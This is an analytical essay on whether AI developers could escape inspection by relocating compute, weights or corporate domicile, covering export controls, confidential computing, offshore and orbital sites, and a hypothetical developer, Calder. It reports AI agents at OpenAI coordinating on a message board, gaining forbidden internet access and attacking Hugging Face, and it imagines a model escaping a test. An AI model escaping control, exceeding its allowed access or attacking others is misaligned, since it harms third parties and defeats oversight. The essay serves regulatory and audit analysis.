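The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings. In its ranking from late November 2026, the largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers and as much computing capacity as 1.475 million H100 chips.

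Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows the construction from February 2025, when workers began clearing land next to an existing building. About 110,000 processors were running by October. By June 2026 the site had at least 440,000, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. This was unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of two to three years for projects of $10 billion to $30 billion.

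According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even at the low end of that range, Colossus 2 would need more power than San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average.

To move a site like this abroad, the owner would have to unplug the chips, ship them and find another place with about a gigawatt of spare power. The owner would earn nothing from them during the move, while competitors kept building. Epoch AI calculates that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a developer that spent a year relocating would fall well behind.

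Builders put data centres where they can get power. The data centres don't need to be near customers, because a model takes much longer to generate an answer than the answer takes to cross the globe. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* suggests that this might be true even for a data centre on the Moon.

### Who owns the machines?

Many developers own no large data centre that they could move. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The table combines Epoch's ranking of the five most powerful sites with its records of who uses them.

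| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computers (MW) | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

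All five are in the United States and belong to American companies. Epoch may have missed some sites elsewhere, but it uses a lower size threshold for foreign sites, so the American lead is probably real. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

A developer that rents compute can switch providers if another has enough capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center owned by a competitor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. But few providers are that large, and a government that wants to stop a model can order the provider to shut it down. If the US government did so, registering the developer in the British Virgin Islands would make no difference, because providers such as Amazon and Oracle are American companies.

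### Export rules follow the chips

A developer could instead build abroad, but it would need chips from companies subject to American law. Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. Its rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan with American technology.

The regulations still require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. But BIS enforces this only for exports to the United Arab Emirates and certain groups of countries, and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. These companies need a licence wherever the chips are going, according to BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

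Domicile therefore matters more here than it does in the AI laws. A Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. A developer without such a parent could currently order chips for many small countries without a licence, but it would be relying on BIS not to enforce a requirement that is still in the regulations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns exporters not to treat the policy as a blanket safe harbour. If a developer planned a site over several years, the policy could change before the later chips arrived.

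Chip makers want to sell to as many countries as possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed frustration in 2025 over delays in a deal to ship chips to the Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. He still waited for the licence. Nvidia has far more to lose from breaking export law than from losing one foreign customer, so a developer can't count on its supplier to resist Washington.

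### The terms in the Gulf

The largest test of American compute abroad is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building a campus with a planned 5 gigawatts of power. The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. Based on the state of construction in November 2025, Epoch AI expected 200 megawatts to be running by December 2026 and the full gigawatt by January 2028.

G42 had to make concessions to get the chips. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, took a seat on G42's board and gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. TNW reports these steps in *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

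In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). G42 said it would run its chips under a compliance system approved under Commerce Department guidelines. By February 2026, it had also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its Emirati clusters in breach of export rules. TNW reports that a State Department official called the system "unprecedented".

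The current terms date from 10 July 2026. Under the new rule in the Federal Register, these recipients can get advanced chips in the Emirates without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Anyone not on the list, including Anthropic, still needs a licence or has to ask BIS to be added. The Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide on such requests within 30 days, and BIS considers the applicant's compliance record.

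G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again for approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define that phrase. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. G42 declined to comment and had not made a final decision. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it noted that the Emirates had also promised to match their investment at home with investment in American data centres.

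A developer that builds in Texas needs no export licence and doesn't have to let American officials monitor who uses its chips. G42 accepted both the licence requirement and the monitoring because it built abroad. The monitoring covers only who has access to the chips, so officials wouldn't learn from it whether a model running on them is dangerous. But a government that can set terms for access could later add terms about testing.

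The United States has less leverage once the chips have arrived, because it can't easily take back a chip in Abu Dhabi. It can still stop further shipments, repairs and software updates, which would leave the site running on ageing equipment. This would matter a great deal to a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, but much less to one that only wants to run an existing model.

The host government has more direct power, because it controls the land, the building permits and the electricity. Even within the United States, builders look for the easiest permits. Epoch notes that Colossus 2's owner put gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A host can also cut off the power or send in the police. The Emirates would probably not do this for another country's regulators, but if the United States asked, they would have to consider the risk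 to their supply of chips. A developer in Abu Dhabi might therefore get some protection from the European Union but very little from the United States. It would also face dangers that it wouldn't face in Texas, since Iran has threatened the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi.

### Can a chip report where it is?

American officials worry that buyers will smuggle chips to places the licence doesn't allow. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location.

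One method of locating a chip measures how long it takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer and make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

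The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine nearby could then respond in its place. It also can't locate a chip that never connects to the internet, although the lack of a response could prompt an inquiry.

Nvidia has resisted making such features compulsory. In August 2025, days after Chinese officials summoned it over suspected tracking in chips sold to China, it said that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built optional location software for customers to install. This is useful to honest data centre owners, but it does little to stop smugglers because they can choose not to install it.

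Location verification would mainly affect a developer that wanted a secret site, since the location of chips installed openly in Abu Dhabi is already known. Secrecy is hard at this scale, though, because Epoch can follow the installation of individual rows of cooling fans in satellite images. A hidden site would have to be much smaller or spread over many buildings.

### The rule on exporting weights

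For four months, the United States also had a rule on exporting the weights themselves. In January 2025, BIS issued a package of controls known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required permission to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, to many countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control on weights would initially have applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

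It also covered certain weights that companies produced abroad with chips made using American technology. A developer that trained such a model in Singapore on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil. An exception helped companies headquartered in the United States and some allied countries.

The rule would also have required some American and allied companies to keep 75% of their AI computing power in the most trusted countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Critics, including seven Republican senators who wrote to the Commerce Secretary, argued that the rule was too burdensome. Its supporters thought strict controls were necessary to keep America's lead in compute.

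On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis. BIS was still amending some of the rule's chip provisions that month, so the provision on weights may also still be in the regulations, though unenforced.

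An American developer can now send its weights to most destinations without a licence for the weights themselves. Sanctions still apply, as do rules against helping with certain weapons and military uses. BIS can also restrict weights through the chips used to train them. In January 2026, it changed its policy to allow more AI chips into China under licence. According to the law firm Fenwick, one condition is that the exporter must verify that the recipient will not pass weights trained on the chips to users who haven't been disclosed to BIS.

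This approach is easier to enforce than a rule on weights alone. A file can leave a country in 27 minutes without passing a customs officer, and BIS might never know. A shipment of chips is easier to stop, and a company that breaks a licence condition risks losing its next order, though somebody still has to discover the breach.

A developer would also have to account for other governments' export rules. China has been considering controls on its own chips and models, according to TNW.

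### Could split-key storage protect a model?

A developer could encrypt its weights, store them in one country and split the decryption key among others, as Telegram says it does with cloud chats. This would work well for a backup that nobody needs to open.

A model that answers customers is different. The chips multiply its weights by numbers derived from each question, so the weights must stay in readable form all day. The developer's system would have to reassemble the key whenever it started a server, so one court order could be enough to obtain the weights, as it could be for Telegram's cloud chats.

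Homomorphic encryption, the main method for computing on data without decrypting it, lets a machine add and multiply encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. It is still far too slow for a model of this size.

The developer could instead split the model. Large models process each word fragment in many layers, one after another, so the developer could keep the first third of the layers in Iceland, the next in Japan and the last in Brazil. A raid on one site would yield only a third of the model, which is of little use alone. But producing each fragment of an answer would require sending data around the world. If each leg took 100 milliseconds, three legs would take 0.3 seconds, and an answer of 500 fragments would take two and a half minutes, so customers would probably go elsewhere. A court could also get around the split by ordering the developer to put a question to the model,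 since the three sites already work together to answer customers.

### What encrypted computation hides

Processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia offer a more practical kind of protection, known as confidential computing. The weights exist in readable form only inside a sealed area of the hardware, which the owner of the machine can't normally look into. A developer could use it on a rented server as follows:

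1. The server loads a program into the sealed area.
2. The processor produces a signed report with a fingerprint of that program. A certificate from the chip maker shows that the processor is genuine.
3. The developer's key server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs and sends the key only if it matches.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and begins to answer customers.

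If somebody alters the program so that it copies the weights, its fingerprint changes and the key isn't sent. The developer no longer has to trust the landlord's staff, but other people still have a good deal of power.

| Who | Can they read the weights? | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord's staff | Not without attacking the hardware | Switch off the server |
| Police who seize the server | Not without attacking the hardware | Keep it and stop the service |
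| Chip maker | Not directly | Vouch for a false chip or stop vouching for a real one |
| Developer | Yes | Release the key, approve a new program or test the model |

Confidential computing is vulnerable to attacks on the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protected systems. They could then fake the reports that Nvidia's protection relies on. The attack requires physical access and expertise, and a government that controls the building can have both. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a curious data center owner than against a determined host government.

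The last row of the table matters most for offshore structures because the developer decides which programs get the key, so a court can order it to approve one that gives examiners access. The examiners may not need the key. They can query the model through the sealed area, as customers do, and the developer can approve deeper tests without letting the weights leave the machine. This could help an inspection, because a developer that fears leaks would have less reason to object.

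A developer might try to give up this power by requiring approval from people in several countries, so that no single court could compel all of them. But the developer would need the same approvals to fix a fault or release an improved model, and would depend on those people never refusing. Like the companies that hold Telegram's keys, the approvers would add little protection if the developer could direct them. A regulator could also penalise the company for choosing an arrangement that prevents it from complying.

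### Telegram's Cocoon

Telegram used this technology to build Cocoon (Confidential Compute Open Network), a computing network that began operating in November 2025. Owners of suitable Nvidia machines run AI models for other people's apps and earn Toncoin, a cryptocurrency closely linked to Telegram. Pavel Durov presented the network as a cheaper and more private alternative to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Telegram is also a customer and has used the network to summarise long posts.

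Cocoon protects a user's question from the person who owns the machine. This goes further than Telegram's cloud chats, which the company's servers must be able to read. Cocoon's machines also have no single owner, so if police in one country seize a machine, the network can send the next question to another.

Strangers run Cocoon's machines, and they have the time and privacy to carry out the kind of hardware attack the researchers demonstrated. A large cloud company at least has guards and a reputation to protect. The network also accepts only approved software, so a court could order whoever approves it to approve a version that records users' questions. Telegram has published Cocoon's code, which gives outsiders a chance to notice such a change.

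Cocoon is a weak precedent for a frontier developer because it runs models whose weights are already public, so it has not had to keep a valuable model secret from the people running it. It also does not train frontier models. Training them requires huge numbers of chips to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, which is why companies put the chips in one place. Researchers have trained smaller models on machines scattered across the internet, but a network of volunteers' servers has far less computing power than Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s.

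### Data centres at sea

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. That state must supervise the ship and can let other states board it. Panama and Liberia, which register many of the world's ships, have agreed to procedures that let American officers board Panamanian and Liberian ships suspected of carrying material for weapons of mass destruction. A ship without a flag has less protection, because a foreign warship may board it to check its status.

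Platforms nearer the coast are also within a state's legal reach. A coastal state governs the first 12 nautical miles much as it governs its land, and it has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles out. A developer could build beyond that line, but the water is usually deep, and the platform would not legally count as an island with its own territorial waters. Its builders would still be nationals of some state and subject to its laws.

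Data centres can work in the sea. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran more than 850 servers in a steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, using about 240 kilowatts of power from the shore. Colossus 2 has more than 5,000 times as much power. An offshore platform on that scale would need a power station, regular deliveries of fuel or parts, and cables or satellite links to its customers. A government could cut off any of these without sending a ship. HavenCo's far smaller operation on a North Sea platform depended on the outside world in the same way.

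### Data centres in orbit

Companies are starting to take computing in space seriously. In November 2025, the American company Starcloud put a satellite carrying an H100 chip into orbit, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. Data centres in orbit would get nearly constant sunlight and need no land.

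Hardware in space is still subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do there. A later convention requires a launching state to register the object, and launching states include the one from whose territory it took off. If a Panamanian company launched its satellite on an American rocket from Florida, the United States would be a launching state and could agree with Panama on which of them registers it.

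Police can't physically reach a satellite to copy its disks, as they could with servers in a building in the Netherlands or Abu Dhabi, and a foreign government would find it very hard to seize the hardware. But a court can still give orders to the operators on the ground who control the satellite.

Scale is also a problem for now. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert 20% of it would need to cover about 4.6 square kilometres to match the power Colossus 2's computers can draw. The satellites would also need large radiators to shed heat. Only a few companies could launch so much equipment, and their governments license the launches.

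### Published weights

Once a developer has published model weights and people have downloaded them, neither the developer nor any government can recall them. A state can order websites in its territory to remove the files, and it can punish people there for using them, but it can't find every copy.

Once the weights are published, therefore, no court order to the developer can bring the model back under control, a protection that offshore storage can't provide. The developer also gives up the model's secrecy. Competitors can use the model, criminals can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't fix a dangerous flaw in copies it doesn't hold.

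Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for a public authority to test the model, because the authority can download the weights and run tests without disclosing them to the developer. It would still need the developer's help to examine the training data or a stronger model that the company hasn't released.

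## Would Telegram's tactics defeat an inspection or audit of an AI developer?

Telegram's tactics probably wouldn't let an AI developer refuse an inspection, but some of them could mislead the inspector. An imaginary developer, Calder, illustrates this. Its parent company is in the British Virgin Islands, and a subsidiary in the Gulf holds the model weights. Calder trains its models on chips rented in Norway, employs 300 researchers through another subsidiary in California, and sells mainly to customers in the EU.

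One of Calder's unreleased models escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers. Calder then faces four demands:

- A US grand jury subpoenas its records of the incident.
- The European Commission asks for access to evaluate the model that Calder sells in Europe.
- Norwegian officials want to visit the data centre.
- An outside auditor begins an audit that Calder has promised but that no law requires.

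### Six tactics against four demands

Nobody has tried all of these tactics for a frontier developer, so the table gives estimates based on how courts and regulators have treated other companies.

| Tactic | US subpoena | EU evaluation | Norwegian site visit | Promised audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered companies | Weak: staff in California can get the records | Weak: the company that sells the model must answer | Weak: officials can go to the landlord | Strong: Calder decides which subsidiaries to include |
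| Scattered storage | Weak while staff in California have access | Weak: examiners can connect remotely | Moderate: much of the evidence is elsewhere | Moderate: the auditor must ask for each record |
| Answering "voluntarily" | Weak: a judge decides whether the court has power | Weak: sales in the EU are enough | Weak: the building is in Norway | No use: the audit is already voluntary |
| Partial answers | Strong, unless a witness or document exposes the gap | Strong for documents, weaker for tests of the model | Strong: machines reveal little about a model's behaviour | Strong: Calder sets the scope |
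| Choosing which governments to answer | Weak | Weak while Calder sells in the EU | Weak | Strong: Calder picks the auditor |
| Threatening to leave | Weak: 300 researchers would have to move | Moderate: it would hurt customers but cost Calder more | Moderate: the landlord would lose a tenant | No use |

Prosecutors would serve the subpoena on the California subsidiary. Its researchers need the incident records to fix the fault, so the subsidiary can obtain them wherever Calder stores them. If only staff in the Gulf could open the records, prosecutors would have to show that the court had jurisdiction over the parent company, as they did with Marc Rich's Swiss company. Meanwhile, they could question the researchers under oath. An American grand jury would find it much harder to question Telegram's developers, who are in Dubai.

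Giving the weights to a Gulf subsidiary protects them less than it seems to. Calder has to load a working copy onto the Norwegian chips to train the model, and onto some machine to answer customers. The Commission's examiners could connect to one of those machines without anyone sending the weights to Brussels. Article 92 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the people with legal authority to represent the company to provide the access, whichever subsidiary holds the files.

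The Gulf government could forbid Calder to cooperate, much as Switzerland seized Rich's documents. The Commission would then learn little about the model, but it could still keep the model off the European market. If the host government defended Calder in this way, Calder might lose most of its customers.

Calder could threaten to leave the EU rather than give access. If it sold 10 billion euros of services a year, including 6 billion in the EU, the maximum fine for refusing access would be 3% of the total, or 300 million euros, while leaving would cost it 6 billion in sales every year. Calder would leave only if it thought disclosure would do even more damage. The threat might still worry officials if European hospitals and banks relied on the model, though those customers could probably switch to similar models.

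Some AI developers already choose which governments to cooperate with. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). It promised "wide-ranging access" for an organisation that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. This was legal because the institute tests models by agreement. Calder couldn't refuse the Commission in the same way while selling in the EU.

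### What could officials learn in Norway?

Visitors to the data centre would see racks of chips and encrypted disks, which reveal almost nothing about how a model behaves. The landlord's records could be more useful. Suppose they show that Calder ran 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so the chips could perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in total. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run could use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

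Suppose Calder has told the Commission that its model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, half the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The chips could have done that in about a day and a half, so officials would want to know what the chips were used for during the other 88 days. Calder might truthfully answer that it used them to serve customers or train several smaller models. The landlord's records therefore give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. But they come from someone other than Calder, and officials could get them without seeing the weights.

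The visit would depend on what Norwegian law allows. Norway isn't in the EU, though it adopts many EU rules, and the Commission couldn't simply send its own inspectors there. If Norwegian officials obtained the records, they would need permission to share them with the Commission.

### The case that the tactics would work

Calder would benefit greatly from delay. If it replaces its main model every four months, a treaty request that takes ten months will produce evidence about a model two generations old. The Commission doesn't need a treaty request, but its own procedure can also take months. Before it asks for access, it may hold what Article 92 calls a structured dialogue, in which it questions a company about its tests and safeguards. In late November 2026, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

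The Hugging Face incident shows how slow an inquiry can be even when the company cooperates. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that in late May one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. The outside researchers published their findings in late August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both about to release new models.

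An inspector also can't easily tell what a company has left out, whereas police who ask Telegram for a phone number can see whether they got one. Suppose Calder has recorded 40 incidents and gives its auditor 30 of the reports. Even if she finds all 30 accurate, her conclusion about the company could be badly wrong, because the worst incidents may be among the missing ten. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make a similar point about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that if either company had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered what had happened.

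The outside researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem. About 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI let the researchers examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. They couldn't test the model that ran 95% of the agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that their understanding changed greatly during their last visit, when they received much more complete data. If they had finished a day or two earlier, they might have published a different account.

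They also had too much to read, with more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries, so they relied on OpenAI's model Sol for much of the analysis, even though Sol had been involved in the activity. An inspector with only six days and no independent tools can therefore get an incomplete picture even if the developer hands over everything.

Calder could also keep its most capable model for internal use. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the law covers a model that only the developer's staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points to a passage in the Act's preamble that could extend the law to such models. Under that passage, a model should count as being on the market if a company builds it into a system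 and puts that system into service. Staff usually need such a system to use a model, so the passage might cover much internal use, but no court has ruled on it.

The Commission can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). That would help if Calder was preparing to sell the model, but perhaps not if it never meant to.

Internal models can be among the most dangerous. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, companies have often not deployed safeguards on these models. American state laws mention internal use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that they leave important boundaries undefined. California's reporting duty is also narrow, covering death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.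 Goyal and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet these criteria, and Calder might not have to report its own incident either.

Finally, Calder would face no legal penalty for limiting a voluntary audit. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. Calder could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls and agree on a narrow scope. Customers might then take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would profit from stricter standards.

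OpenAI's recent agreements with outside evaluators show how much discretion a voluntary promise leaves a developer. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including the research groups Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If he is right, OpenAI has kept its promise to the president while giving less access than Altman offered, and no regulator can require it to give more.

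### The case that they would fail

Calder depends on others far more than Telegram does. A small team can run a messaging service, and most of Telegram's users pay nothing. Calder needs tens of thousands of advanced chips from one of a few suppliers, all of which must follow American export rules. Its data centre uses so much electricity that outsiders can find it from permits and satellite images.

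Calder's researchers have homes and families in California. Competitors, former colleagues and others in their professional networks know who many of them are, so Calder couldn't easily hide them from a grand jury. If it told them to move to the Gulf, some would probably join a competitor instead. The researchers also know which incidents are missing from a report. California protects employees who report serious dangers, and the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler.

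Regulators can also put pressure on a developer through its European customers. Banks and hospitals have regulators of their own and would probably stop using a model if the Commission withdrew it from the market. Regulators have already put pressure on Clearview AI this way, by fining or warning its customers in Europe.

This argument is convincing that Calder could not safely refuse to cooperate. Calder could delay each of the three governments, but ignoring any of them would endanger its staff, its chips or its sales. The argument is much less convincing that Calder would answer fully, because it could let examiners in, keep its suppliers and customers happy, and still leave ten incidents out of a report. OpenAI's control over the Hugging Face inquiry suggests that Calder would have the same opportunity if the whole company were in San Francisco.

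Inspectors can best guard against omissions by comparing records that different people created for different purposes, such as the compute accounts, incident reports and meeting notes that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see. If Calder's compute records show a two-week training run, there should also be test results for the model it produced. If nobody can find any, the auditor can ask why. A company could falsify several sets of records so that they matched, but that would involve more people, any of whom could later reveal it.

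Testing the model can also reveal things documents leave out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect when four large language models were lying. Access to one internal layer of a model provided most of the benefit, and further layers added little. On kinds of lies that weren't in the detectors' training data, extra access did not always help, but larger detectors still did better. An inspector who can't get full access might therefore bargain for one internal layer and more computing power. The four models had published weights and were smaller than today's leading models, so the results may not apply to a frontier system.

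### Requiring someone to answer

Calder's parent company could claim that nobody in the EU represents it. The AI Act addresses this by requiring an authorised representative in the EU, which spares the Commission the trouble Germany had delivering letters to Telegram in Dubai.

Authoritarian governments can use the same rule to coerce companies by threatening their local staff. In 2021, Russia threatened to prosecute local employees of Google and Apple before the companies removed Alexei Navalny's voting app from their stores. Civil-liberties groups have objected to laws in Russia and India that require foreign technology companies to keep staff in the country. Using an outside firm as the representative reduces this danger because the firm has no control over the product, but it is also less able to make the developer comply.

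### Treating silence as failure

If Calder refuses to let anyone test its model, a regulator could treat the model as having failed the test. US law does this with medicines, which count as adulterated if their factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection, even if nobody has found a fault in them. The rule also applies to foreign factories, whose products US officials can stop at the border. A factory owner therefore gains nothing by refusing an inspection to hide a fault.

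The EU has a milder rule for AI. Its evaluation rules let the European Commission reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Calder couldn't be sure that a partial answer had ended the matter, because a whistleblower might reveal the rest a year later.

Both rules can be unfair to a company with a good reason for its silence. It may have lost a record by accident, or another country's law may forbid it to answer. Regulators may also ask for too much and then punish the company for failing to produce it. A fair version of the rule would need a published list of the records developers must keep, and a judge to hear disputes. It would also work only if the regulator notices the silence. For example, Calder's auditor can't mark the company down for withholding ten incident reports if she doesn't know they exist.

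Auditors can apply a weaker form of the rule themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) draws on the distinction in professional auditing between reasonable and limited assurance. An auditor with enough access can give reasonable assurance, a positive conclusion that the safeguards work. With less access, she can give only limited assurance, which usually means that she found no sign of a problem. If Calder withheld its technical records, its customers would see the weaker wording in the report.

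### Access as a condition of sale or chip supply

The EU already makes access to a model a condition of selling it there, and the US used a similar condition to gain access to the auditors of Chinese companies whose shares traded in New York. China had kept American inspectors from examining those auditors for more than a decade. In 2020, Congress passed a law to ban trading in the companies' shares after three years without inspections. China agreed to admit the inspectors in August 2022, and in December the US audit regulator said it had complete access for the first time. The inspectors had no more power on Chinese territory than before, but refusing them could now end US trading in the companies' shares.

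The United States could likewise make access to Calder's model a condition of supplying chips to its Norwegian landlord. It already monitors who uses American chips in Abu Dhabi, though it does not test the models that run on them. The condition would affect Calder even if it stopped selling in the United States, and it could cover models for internal use, because Calder needs chips to train those too. But if Calder refused, the landlord's other customers could lose their chips, and chip buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers over time.

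Critics also worry about giving one government this much discretion. Semafor reported that the Trump administration told AI companies in 2026 that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A company can't easily challenge conditions it isn't allowed to read, and a government could use secret conditions to favour its friends.

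The examiners may not be independent either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. A foreign developer might reasonably fear that its test results would reach people with political or commercial interests in them. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but lengthen the process.

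### Duties on data centre operators

Calder's landlord knows how many chips Calder rents and when they are running. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some of those training large models. An EU version of this rule could help officials check developers' claims about compute use. Campaigners asked for such checks in the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises.

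Checking the data centre landlord's records is probably the best remedy for a false declaration about the size of a training run, since the landlord has less reason to lie than Calder does. It wouldn't work for a developer that owns its data centres, as Meta does. If Calder rented from several landlords, a regulator would have to combine their records, because no single landlord could report the whole run.

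Industry groups objected to the American proposal because it would be costly and might drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. Reporting could also expose customers' legitimate secrets, such as a pattern of compute use that shows a drug company is close to a discovery. Operators could limit the harm by reporting only very large runs and giving regulators the amount of compute without any of the customer's data.

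### Personal liability

Calder's parent could ignore a fine if it kept no money in Europe, but its managers couldn't so easily ignore the threat of arrest. Pavel Durov's arrest in France is an example. Britain's Online Safety Act has a more precise rule for online services. It lets the regulator require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. That manager commits an offence if the company fails to answer and she didn't take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

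An advantage of this rule is that it punishes a manager for withholding information, not for everything a user or a model does. The French and Russian cases against Durov are both much broader. Applied to Calder, the rule would give one person in the company a strong reason to find the ten missing reports.

The threat might also lead Calder to name someone with little authority, or make good managers unwilling to take the job. A manager who feared prison might send regulators everything, leaving them with the same mass of unread transcripts that the researchers faced at OpenAI. The rule is hard to enforce against someone who stays in the Gulf, and a repressive government could copy it.

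### Shared inspections

Each of the three governments would see only part of Calder. The grand jury would have the incident records, the Commission access to the model, and Norwegian officials the landlord's records. Unless they shared what they had, each might accept an answer that one of the others could have disproved. If they did share it, they could compare the incident reports with the compute records and ask the researchers in California about any gap.

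Grand jury secrecy would stop American prosecutors from sharing information freely, and the European Commission has to protect business secrets, so the governments would need an agreement in advance. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter asks the EU to support. The Commission is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has said this will take time.

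Developers would have good reason to worry about their secrets, because spies would have more chances to steal the weights with each additional government that could examine them. Some governments also want such models for their own armies and companies. Inspectors could reduce the risk by sharing their conclusions but not the weights, or by all using the same secure machine to test the model. States that distrust each other might still refuse to accept a conclusion they couldn't check.

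### Who should the auditors answer to?

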